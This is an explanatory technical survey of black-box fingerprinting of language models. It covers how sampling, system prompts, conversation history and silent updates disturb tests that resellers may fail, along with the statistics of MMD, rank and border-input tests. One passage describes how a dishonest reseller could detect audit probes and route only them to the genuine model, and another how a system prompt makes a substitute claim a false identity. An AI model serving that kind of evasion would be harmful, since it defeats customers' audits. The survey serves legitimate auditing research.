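# What Weakens Black-Box Fingerprints of Language Models: Sampling Randomness, System Prompts, Refusals, Conversation History and Silent Updates

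## What a behavioural fingerprint is and what can disturb it

A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in a language model's answers that outsiders can use to recognise the model. They need only black-box access, meaning the ability to send prompts and read the replies. Customers, auditors and model owners rely on fingerprints because they can't directly check the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), which are on someone else's servers.

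A customer who pays a reseller for OpenAI's GPT-5 sends prompts to the reseller's endpoint (one address at which one provider serves a named model) and gets text back, but nothing in the text proves which model wrote it. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, points out that the reseller can send some or all requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three resellers. At two of them, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with only nine billion parameters. They treat the match as evidence of substitution (serving a different model from the one named), but not proof.

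A model's answer when asked its name is not reliable evidence of which model it is. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found open models that call themselves ChatGPT or GPT-3, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that a suitable system prompt made every substitute identify itself as the model it had replaced. The customer therefore has to identify the model from how it answers other prompts, which depends on much besides its weights.

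### From prompt to answer

A model produces an answer in roughly five steps. A stressor is anything that changes the model's answers during these steps, and so disturbs its fingerprint, without anyone intending to defeat the test. The five stressors act at different steps.

1. The provider assembles the input. The customer's message rarely travels alone. In front of it may stand a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the deployer that the user usually can't see, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that a search component has retrieved. System prompts are one stressor, and conversation history and retrieved text are another. The hidden part can be long: when Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, sent a one-line question with no system prompt, the bill for Grok 4.7 showed 1,247 input tokens, against 12 for GPT-4o.
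2. The model scores every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model computes one number for each token in its vocabulary. The numbers depend on the input and the weights, and slightly on the hardware and software that do the arithmetic. Silent updates act mainly here, for instance when a provider installs new weights or stores the old ones at lower precision (quantisation).
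3. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities, after dividing them by the temperature, a setting whose higher values make answers more varied. It may also discard unlikely tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the usual version, top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest words, up to a total probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. These sampling settings are the stressor at this step.
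4. The software draws one token at random from what is left, adds it to the text, and returns to step 2 until the answer is complete. An early draw that falls differently can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.
5. Refusals can cut in at more than one point. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, in which case the refusal comes out of steps 2 to 4 like any other text. A separate filter can also block the request beforehand or replace the answer afterwards. Either way the tester may collect a stock phrase where the fingerprint should have been.

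The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, stress that providers assemble the configuration when a request arrives and update its layers on separate schedules, often without changing the public model name. Answers can change even when the provider is honest. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, and a compiler fault that month sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Honest providers also choose different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for auditing endpoints, lists temperatures, cut-offs, repetition penalties and default system prompts among the settings that providers choose, usually without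 documenting them.

### Kinds of fingerprint

To plant a fingerprint, the owner trains the model before release to give a secret reply to a secret prompt, and can later send that prompt to a suspect service and look for the reply. A natural fingerprint is a pattern that the model has without such training. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of the field, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) use "fingerprint" only for natural ones and call planted ones watermarks, but other papers don't always do so. Planting requires extra training, may make the model somewhat worse, and comes too late for a model already released. The reseller's customer can't plant a fingerprint.

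The distinction between natural and planted fingerprints is not sharp. Some methods search for prompts to which an unmodified model happens to give one peculiar reply, then use the prompt and reply much as an owner would use a planted pair. These fingerprints are still natural, because nobody changed the weights to create them, but they probably share a weakness with planted pairs. Both depend on particular replies, so a filter that blocks the prompt removes the evidence completely. A fingerprint made of many weak habits of wording should degrade more gradually.

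Methods also differ in who picks the prompts. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting active when the tester can submit queries and read the outputs, and passive when the tester sees only outputs to queries that someone else controls. A passive method might train a classifier on ordinary replies to identify the model from its word choice. An active method sends probes, which are prompts used only to collect fingerprint evidence. Parikh uses probes that call for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound". With forty answers, this method identifies the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

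Active testers can choose prompts that separate models well, but those prompts are conspicuous. Tian trained a simple text classifier that recognised 98% of the probes in four common families and mistook 1% of real user requests for probes, though plain factual fill-in questions were much harder to spot. A dishonest reseller could use such a classifier to send the probes to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Passive testers avoid this problem because they send no probes, but they have to work with whatever topics and conversation histories appear in the traffic.

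### Three questions

People use fingerprints to answer at least three different questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

Copyright owners and buyers want to know which family a model belongs to. Shao and colleagues consider a model derived from a source model if it inherited a substantial part of the source's learned parameters. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to establish such descent from answers alone. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 under its own brand and hasn't disclosed which existing model, if any, it started from. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match among the 94 models. This shows that the two answer alike, but not that one descends from the other. A fingerprint used to establish descent has to survive further training and quantisation, because a derived model will often have gone through both.

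A reseller's customer wants to know whether an endpoint serves the named model, and even a close relative of that model is the wrong product. In an audit of 96 endpoints, Parikh found one sold as Llama 4 Maverick that served Gemma 4, a model from a different developer. In a ranking of 94 candidate models by how well each explained the endpoint's answers, Maverick came 91st.

A company that has built software on an endpoint may care only whether the endpoint has changed since the last check. It can compare the endpoint's current responses with earlier ones without knowing which model produced them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines stability as a consistent distribution of responses to a fixed set of prompts under fixed user-visible settings. By that definition, a new system prompt counts as a change just as new weights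 do.

Parikh's audit ran two tests on each of 96 endpoints. The first looked for the model that best explained the answers, and for 92 endpoints this was the model they claimed to be. The second compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and flagged 22 as different. Eighteen of those 22 had passed the first test, so a difference between providers does not necessarily mean that an endpoint is running the wrong model. One source of such differences was whether the provider let the model reason before answering. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints and on no call at three.

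### Different between models, alike within one

A probe that is meant to name a model has two jobs, and Pasquini and colleagues wrote both down for LLMmap, their active fingerprinting tool. The first is that different models should answer it differently. Write $M_v(q)$ for the output of model version $v$ on prompt $q$, and $d$ for some measure of distance between outputs. The best prompt $q^*$ is then the one with the largest average distance over pairs of versions:

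$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,d\big(M_v(q),\,M_{v'}(q)\big)\big]$$

The other job is to get similar answers from one model however a deployer has set it up. With $s$ and $s'$ standing for two configurations of the same version $v$, the best prompt has the smallest average distance between them:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\,d\big(s(M_v(q)),\,s'(M_v(q))\big)\big]$$

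A prompt can easily satisfy either formula alone. "What is two plus two?" gets the same answer from almost any model under almost any configuration, so it doesn't distinguish models. A request for a poem gets different answers from different models, but also from two runs of the same model. "What's your name?" separates many models until a deployer writes a different name into the system prompt. "Who created you?" proved a better probe because system prompts disturb the answer less. LLMmap uses eight prompts chosen to complement one another, because a prompt that is weak alone can help in combination. The experiments with system prompts and application wrappers test how well this holds up.

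How well the second formula measures a probe depends on which configurations are in the average. LLMmap's set covers sampling settings, system prompts and frameworks such as retrieval. It leaves out earlier conversation, because in the formal model, one query has no effect on the next, and silent updates, because the version $v$ stays fixed. A probe could therefore score very well on this measure and still fail after earlier conversation or a silent update.

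### Misses and false alarms

The simplest test for substitution measures the distance between an endpoint's answers and reference answers known to come from the genuine model. It flags the endpoint when this distance exceeds a threshold. A stressor can increase or decrease the distance.

| | Answers close to the reference | Answers far from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint serves the named model | Correct pass | False alarm, e.g. a hidden system prompt has changed an honest model's answers |
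| Endpoint serves another model | Miss, e.g. the substitute has picked up the named model's style from earlier turns | Correct detection |

Conversation history can make a fingerprint test miss a substitute model or flag the genuine one. When Tian switched conversations from Claude Sonnet to the cheaper Claude Haiku, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 0.87 to 0.54 because Haiku's replies became more like the earlier turns in style. Active probes still detected the substitutes, but random-number probes also flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations when their threshold had been set on fresh ones.

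Even low error rates can produce many false accusations when few endpoints cheat. Zhang and colleagues built six test endpoints, three honest and three substituting, and LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones in 3% of decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. If four of every hundred endpoints on a market served a substitute model, a tester with those error rates would catch an average of 3.8 of them and wrongly accuse 2.9 honest ones, so more than two in five accusations would be false. If a stressor raised the false-positive rate to 28%, false accusations would outnumber true ones by about seven to one.

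The natural defence is to collect references under many legitimate configurations and set the threshold so that nearly all answers from honest providers pass. This reduces false alarms but increases misses, sometimes by a lot. In *API-TAIL*'s main comparison on short answers, two established statistical tests calibrated this way and given 200 requests had zero power to detect a provider that used a substitute model for one request in ten.

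### When the disturbance is the signal

All five stressors make it harder to identify which model is answering, but they may be what someone checking for changes wants to detect. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts identification methods, which often try to ignore small variations in a model, with change detection, which should trigger on any change, however small. The paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. An identity test designed to ignore system prompts would correctly have reported the same model throughout, but a company that depended on Grok would have wanted to be alerted to the changes.

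The criterion for choosing probes is also reversed when the goal is to detect change. Chauvin and colleagues look for border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's top choice. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie and visibly alter the answers. Such prompts would score poorly on LLMmap's second formula because their answers are unstable, but that instability is what makes them useful for detecting change.

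Small changes can take longer to detect. Leshin and colleagues changed one thing at a time on a model they hosted themselves, while their monitoring system took a new fingerprint every hour. The system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantisation at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

An alarm of this kind does not identify the cause of a change. In December 2025 the same system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that Parasail had moved to another hardware provider. Without that reply, a swapped model would have explained the flag equally well.

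## Theory: how sampling randomness limits any test

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, but a tester sees only answers sampled from those probabilities, so two batches from the same model will differ a little. The tester has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The number of answers needed depends on the prompt, the temperature and how much the probabilities have changed.

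### The softmax formula

Serving software turns a model's token scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the result unchanged. With just two candidate tokens whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the higher-scoring token has probability

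$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Take a prompt that calls for "yes" or "no", and suppose "yes" scores higher by 1. Its probability is 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. A tester could compare the share of "yes" answers at the two settings, using a test with a 5% level (it wrongly flags identical distributions 5% of the time) and 80% power (it flags a real difference of this size 80% of the time). The usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each side is

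$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 105$$

So about 105 short answers from each setting are enough to distinguish the two, even though the weights are identical. A customer who took that result as proof that the provider had swapped the model would accuse an honest provider.

Smaller differences take far more answers to detect, since $n$ grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling temperature 1 from temperature 0.9 on the same prompt takes about 6,600 answers at each temperature. This is probably part of why the monitoring system of Leshin and colleagues was so slow to detect a small drop in temperature.

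Answers to a single prompt can't show whether the weights or the temperature changed. A gap of 2 at temperature 1 gives the same probability, 0.88, as a gap of 1 at temperature 0.5, so either change can have the same effect on the answers. Using several prompts can help distinguish them, because a temperature change scales every gap by the same factor, while a change of weights generally doesn't. But standard tests only measure whether two sets of answers differ, so detecting this pattern requires a test designed for it.

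Randomness comes from the model's scores as well as from temperature sampling. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) call the sampling randomness intentional and the randomness in the scores unintentional. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for yours. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages. This noise is tiny next to the sampling noise at ordinary temperatures, but it becomes important near temperature zero.

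### Comparing two sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat the audit of an endpoint as a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference. The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the reference's distribution of answers $P$ equals the endpoint's distribution $Q$.

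Their measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k$, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. Writing $y$ and $y'$ for two independent answers to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,k(y,y')$$

This is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity across the two sets. If both sets come from one distribution, the terms cancel. In the yes-or-no example, let the kernel be 1 when two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Two answers at temperature 1 agree with probability 0.607, two at temperature 0.5 with probability 0.790, and one from each with probability 0.676, so the discrepancy is 0.045.

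*AgentProv* (2026), which audits services through their models' choice of tools, uses the same yes-or-no kernel on a fixed menu of options. In this setting, the discrepancy is the squared distance between two lists of frequencies, and enough samples will reveal any difference. This helps detect a switch to a cheaper model, but it also means the test can flag a service merely for running at a temperature of 0.95.

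Longer answers need another kernel. Two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so a kernel that rewards only exact matches has nothing to count in a small sample. Gao and colleagues use one based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the test pads shorter answers to that length. To estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce, the tester can pool the two sets, shuffle the labels many times and recompute the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the one under the original labels.

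The Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it misses differences in how tokens are combined, as Gao and colleagues prove in an appendix. Suppose one model answers "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another answers "red blue" or "blue red" with equal probability. Each position is red half the time for both models, so the discrepancy is zero even though they never give the same answer. Real models rarely differ only in how they combine tokens, and the kernel did better than the alternatives in most of the laboratory tests.

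In those tests the reference was a full-precision model, and the alternatives were versions of the same model with quantised weights or watermarked output. With 25 prompts, 10 answers per prompt and a temperature of 1, the median power was 77.4%, but power varied widely. The test caught an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B every time but an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more often than it flagged an unchanged model. It also flagged a difference in temperature alone, 1 versus 0.5, in every trial. The test can therefore flag an honest provider with a different default temperature more often than one that has quantised the weights without saying so.

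### Ranking one answer among many

Asking an endpoint the same question ten times is expensive, and a dishonest provider might notice the repetition. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask each question once and compare the reply with 100 answers from a genuine copy of the model that they run on their own machine.

The comparison uses one score per answer, the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A token's rank is its place among all the tokens the genuine copy could have produced at that point, with rank 1 the most probable. An answer made up of top-ranked or nearly top-ranked tokens scores near zero. Zhu and colleagues tried four other scores, including the plain log-likelihood, and this one separated models best.

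For prompt $i$, let $s_i$ be the score of the endpoint's answer and $s_{ij}$ the scores of the $m$ reference answers. The rank statistic is the share of reference answers that score lower, with ties broken by a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_{ij}\}\Big)$$

If the endpoint serves the genuine model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts the values of $r_i$ should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the sorted values $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ depart from an even spread:

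$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n} - r_{(i)}\Big)^2$$

In the yes-or-no example, a temperature mismatch shifts the ranks towards zero. With the reference at temperature 1, every "yes" gets a rank between 0 and 0.73, and every "no" gets a higher one. An endpoint running at temperature 0.5 answers "yes" 88% of the time, so 88% of its ranks fall below 0.73 instead of the expected 73%, and the test eventually flags it.

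Zhu and colleagues also calculate how many prompts are needed to detect a small change. They assume that token probabilities follow a power law, in which the $k$-th most likely token has probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, and that a provider shifts $\alpha$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ without changing the order of the tokens. The number of prompts needed then grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. They present this shift as a kind of attack, but an ordinary change of temperature has the same effect under the power-law assumption, because dividing the scores by $T$ changes the exponent from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/T$ and preserves the order. The attack is then mathematically indistinguishable from an honest provider's choice of temperature.

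With 100 requests to the endpoint for each test, the rank test usually had more power than MMD, but it still had little in the hard cases. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to a substitute from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. For a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the average was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for MMD. For the 8-bit version, both averaged about 0.05.

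### What the tests take for granted

Both tests assume matched settings. Gao and colleagues define their problem for two distributions "with the same decoding parameters", and Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, repeat the condition when they apply the MMD test. Zhu and colleagues keep the decoding parameters, including temperature, equal in their main experiments. They also argue that a test should flag a mismatch in these settings, because a customer who asked for one temperature and got another has reason to complain. That argument is reasonable where the provider lets customers set the temperature, but it helps less where the provider fixes the temperature without disclosing it, because the tester then has no setting to match.

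MMD compares only text, so its reference can be answers from the same endpoint a month earlier. The rank test needs scores from a genuine copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights. *DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests check answers against a distribution and don't rely on a random seed shared with the provider. A shared seed would let the tester replay the provider's draws. Since these tests don't use one, the tester can average out the sampling noise only by collecting more answers.

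Even the format of the text has to match. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service, MMD flagged it in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer. A kernel that compares texts position by position greatly overstates this difference, because one missing character shifts everything after it. After they restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

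One way to relax the assumption is to accept several references. Gao and colleagues treat both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, and reject only if the endpoint differs significantly from each:

$$\text{reject if}\quad p_1 < \alpha \ \text{ and }\ p_2 < \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the p-values against the two references. The test wrongly flags an endpoint that matches either reference at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, so the guarantee still holds. A tester could add references at several temperatures in the same way, but more substitutes would then pass.

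Another way is to change the hypothesis, because with enough data almost any two endpoints will fail a test of exact equality. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that statisticians have also studied MMD with robust hypotheses, which tolerate small departures from equality. Somebody still has to decide how large a departure is acceptable, and statistics can't settle that for a customer who doesn't know what range of settings honest providers use.

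### Why a tie is so sensitive

The tests above take the prompts as given. Chauvin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on change detection, ask which prompts and temperature make a change in the weights easiest to detect. They consider only very small changes and only the first token of the answer.

Let $h$ be the direction in which the weights move and $\epsilon$ the size of the move. For the best possible test, with $n$ draws and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the probability of missing the change approaches

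$$\Pr\big(\mathcal{N}(0,1) \le Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is a standard normal variable and $Q_\alpha$ is the value it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Everything about the prompt and the temperature enters through one number, the signal-to-noise ratio SNR. For a language model its square is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{T^2}\; h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma(\mathbf{p})\, J_z\, h, \qquad \Sigma(\mathbf{p}) = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^{\top}$$

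The matrix $J_z$ measures how fast each token's score changes with the weights. The matrix $\Sigma(\mathbf{p})$ is the covariance of the drawn token, which is zero when one token is certain and large when several are likely.

With two tokens the formula becomes simple enough to derive by hand. If the gap between the scores changes slightly, the probability $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)/T$, which is the signal. The variance of a single draw is $p(1-p)$, which is the noise. Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise leaves

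$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

multiplied by the squared speed at which the gap itself moves. The table gives this term for an exact tie and for two gaps.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | practically 0 |

At temperature 1, the choice of prompt hardly affects how informative each draw is. At temperature 0.1, a draw from a tied prompt (one with a gap of 0) is more than 5,000 times as informative as a draw from a prompt with a gap of 1. Suppose a change in the weights moves the gap by 0.05, and the tester knows the old distribution exactly. By the formula, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about 9,900 draws from a tied prompt at temperature 1 and about 100 at temperature 0.1. For a prompt with a gap of 1, lowering the temperature from 1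 to 0.1 increases the number of draws needed from about 12,600 to about 540,000.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this split is general. As the temperature falls to zero, $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ goes to zero if a single token has the highest score, but grows without limit for almost every direction of change if two or more tokens share the highest score. When one token clearly scores highest, a model at low temperature gives that token every time, both before and after a small change. When two tokens tie, the model picks randomly between them, and even a very small change in favour of one makes it give that token every time.

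The column for a gap of 0.1 shows that an almost-tied prompt gets more sensitive as the temperature falls, but only to a point. The two-token term peaks when the temperature is about 0.42 times the gap. Below that, the model picks the leading token more and more often, and the prompt eventually becomes useless for the test.

Exact ties are also convenient because the two tokens split their shared probability equally at any temperature. Changing the temperature can make other tokens more or less likely, but it doesn't affect this equal split. In a near-tie, the split does change with temperature. With a gap of 0.1, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the leading token's share from 0.73 to 0.88, the same increase as in the yes-or-no example.

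### From theorem to procedure

Chauvin and colleagues turn the theorem into a method called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs no access to the model's scores.

1. To find border inputs, the tester sends very short random prompts, often a single token, at the lowest temperature available. Each prompt goes out three times, and the tester keeps those that produce at least two different first tokens.
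2. The tester then samples each border input many more times (50 in the experiments) and records which tokens occur. This is the reference.
3. At every later check, the tester sends the border inputs again a few times and compares the tokens that occur with those in the reference. In the basic version, a token that appears on one side and not on the other counts as a change.

Three draws per candidate is a compromise between detecting ties and limiting queries. Three draws reveal a two-way tie 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two draws. A fourth draw would be worth the extra queries only if more than three-quarters of all candidates were border inputs.

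The error bounds rest on an idealised picture in which the $k$ tied tokens are equally likely and nothing else ever appears. With $n_1$ reference draws and $n_2$ draws at the check, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$k\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{n_1} + k\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)^{n_2}$$

If a change breaks the tie so that only one of the $k$ tokens survives, the probability of missing it is at most $k^{-n_1}$. With 50 reference draws and a two-way tie, this is less than one in a hundred trillion, so nearly all the risk is of false alarms. For three draws at the check, the second term is $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$. This bound is exact, because three tosses of a fair coin come out all heads or all tails a quarter of the time, and the tester cannot distinguish that result from a broken tie. Reducing the false-alarm risk below 1% takes eight draws for a two-way tie and, by the same bound,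 fifteen for a three-way tie.

Adding prompts increases the basic rule's false alarm rate. If a mismatch on any one of five prompts counts as a change, the rule flags an unchanged model in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore use the total variation distance, averaged over the prompts. For each prompt, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of token frequencies.

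Averaging over prompts works because an unchanged model rarely produces large distances on most of them at once. Suppose the reference for each of five prompts is an even split between two answers, and each check draws three responses per prompt. Three draws that all agree give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. With an unchanged model, the three draws agree on a given prompt a quarter of the time, on at least four of the five prompts 1.6% of the time, and on all five in only one of 1,024 checks. If a change breaks all five ties, the draws agree on every prompt. Fifteen requests can therefore separate the two cases well if the change affects most of the prompts. If it breaks only one or two ties, the average distance may stay within the range that chance produces.

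### The laboratory test

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark for their 2025 paper to measure how small a change a method can detect. It takes an open model and makes altered copies, from barely changed to ruined, by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. For B3IT, they used nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and widened the range of changes. Fine-tuning ranged from a single training step on one example to 4,096 steps.

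The researchers searched 20,000 short prompts per model and found 105 to 1,182 border inputs, or roughly 0.5% to 6%. One model, OLMo-2 7B, began every answer with the same token, so they used the second token of its answers instead. During the search they mixed in other traffic to imitate the numerical noise of a busy server.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. B3IT reached 0.9 with five prompts and three draws each, and hourly checks cost about $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best black-box method, the MMD test of Gao and colleagues run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning.

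The result supports the theory on its most important point, the choice of prompts. Five prompts with ten draws each also did better than one prompt with fifty, as the calculation above would suggest. B3IT did nearly as well as a method that reads log probabilities directly, taken from the 2025 paper. Log probabilities carry more information, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025 returned them.

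An area of 0.9 still allows many false alarms in continuous use. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. A user would have to wait for several alarms in a row before believing that the endpoint had changed. The benchmark also contains only changes to the weights, so it doesn't measure how well B3IT detects a new system prompt or a new server.

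### Dependent draws and moving settings

All these guarantees assume that each answer is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Chauvin and colleagues assume independence to keep the mathematics tractable, but their explanation of border inputs shows why it is doubtful. Exact ties between token scores occur often only because computers round numbers and the arithmetic varies from one request to the next. At temperature zero, the alternation between two tokens may therefore come largely from server noise, which depends on what other customers are sending. Three requests in the same second could easily share a batch and an outcome, in which case the formula would count three draws where there is only one draw's worth of information.

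Caching has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that the provider Fireworks disclosed semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one. If a cache returned one stored token three times, B3IT would record a broken tie. In a two-sample test, 105 answers consisting of 21 stored answers repeated five times each would provide about as much information as 21 independent answers.

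Commercial endpoints may not handle temperature zero as the theorem assumes. Chauvin and colleagues found that many of the commercial endpoints they tried behaved differently at zero than just above it, and they suspect that the serving software has special rules for that setting. They couldn't apply the method to two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon's Bedrock service. These endpoints reason before they answer and hide the reasoning, so users never see the first token.

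Keeping settings fixed is just as hard. Cai and colleagues generated answers to 100 prompts with Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on their own machines, always taking the most probable token, and requested the same from several commercial services. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attributed to non-deterministic computation and differences between the providers' software. They also found large MMD values between instances of the same model, even with a reputable provider. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate in theory can therefore flag honest providers much more often, because the null hypothesis of exact equality is already false for them.

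Customers can't see some of the relevant settings. Llama-3.1's standard template for wrapping a user's message includes the current date. Gao and colleagues discovered that the services they tested in the summer of 2024 were leaving out the date when the input token counts the services recorded didn't match their own. They switched their reference to the older Llama-3 template. By October, Together AI had started including the date. A tester still using the summer's reference would have unknowingly compared different prompts, and taking more samples would not have corrected the error.

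## Experiments with temperature and other decoding settings

A provider's temperature setting can disturb a fingerprint in two ways. Some methods look for one particular reply, such as a planted secret word, which appears less often as the temperature rises. Others compare how often each answer occurs with how often it occurred in the reference, so a temperature different from the reference's can cause errors, as easily when it is lower as when it is higher.

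### Waiting for one reply

In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) planted fingerprints meant to survive merging, which averages the weights of several models to combine their skills. The owner trains the model to answer a 32-token string of near-gibberish with a single word, such as "transformer". To test temperature, the researchers merged a fingerprinted WizardMath-7B in equal parts with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The merged model's answers began with the planted word every time at temperatures from 0.4 to 2.0, and 87% of the time at 3.0, which is far above the usual range of 0 to 1. Changing top-p between 0.90 and 1.00 made no difference.

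The standard setup sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens. This probably helped at the extreme temperatures, because thousands of unlikely tokens would otherwise have gained a share of the probability. Two older methods scored between 0% and 9% in the same sweep, but model merging had already destroyed their fingerprints, so these scores can't show how well the methods withstand changes in temperature.

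The planted word still appears under random sampling because training makes it extremely likely, but not every reply can be made that likely, which limits what an owner can plant. At the standard temperature of 0.7, single words and two-digit numbers came back every time, ten-word sentences 66% of the time on average, and 20-digit numbers 53%. Random strings of five characters never came back. Long replies are less reliable because the model draws each token in turn. If each of ten tokens has a 96% chance of appearing, all ten appear together only 66% of the time. Short, natural replies are more reliable but weaker evidence, since another model is more likely to produce "transformer" by chance than a particular 20-digit number. None of the seven other models that Yamabe and colleagues tried gave the planted word, but seven is a small sample.

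Raising the temperature weakens detection more when an owner plants many fingerprints in a model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) used ordinary sentence openings as prompts. For each reply, they chose a token just outside the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability, so that it was sensible but uncommon. Before training, the model gave these replies an average probability of 1.4%. Training raises this probability, but by less when the model holds more fingerprints. On a Llama-3.1-8B model with 1,024 fingerprints, detection fell as the temperature rose, but general performance fell faster, so a thief who tried to hide the fingerprints this way would spoil the model first.

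Asking each question several times would recover some of the loss. If a reply has a 30% chance of appearing on each request, it will appear at least once in five requests 83% of the time. To save requests, Nasery and colleagues instead trained the model on two valid replies for each prompt, so that both of its most likely tokens count as a match. This improved detection at higher temperatures.

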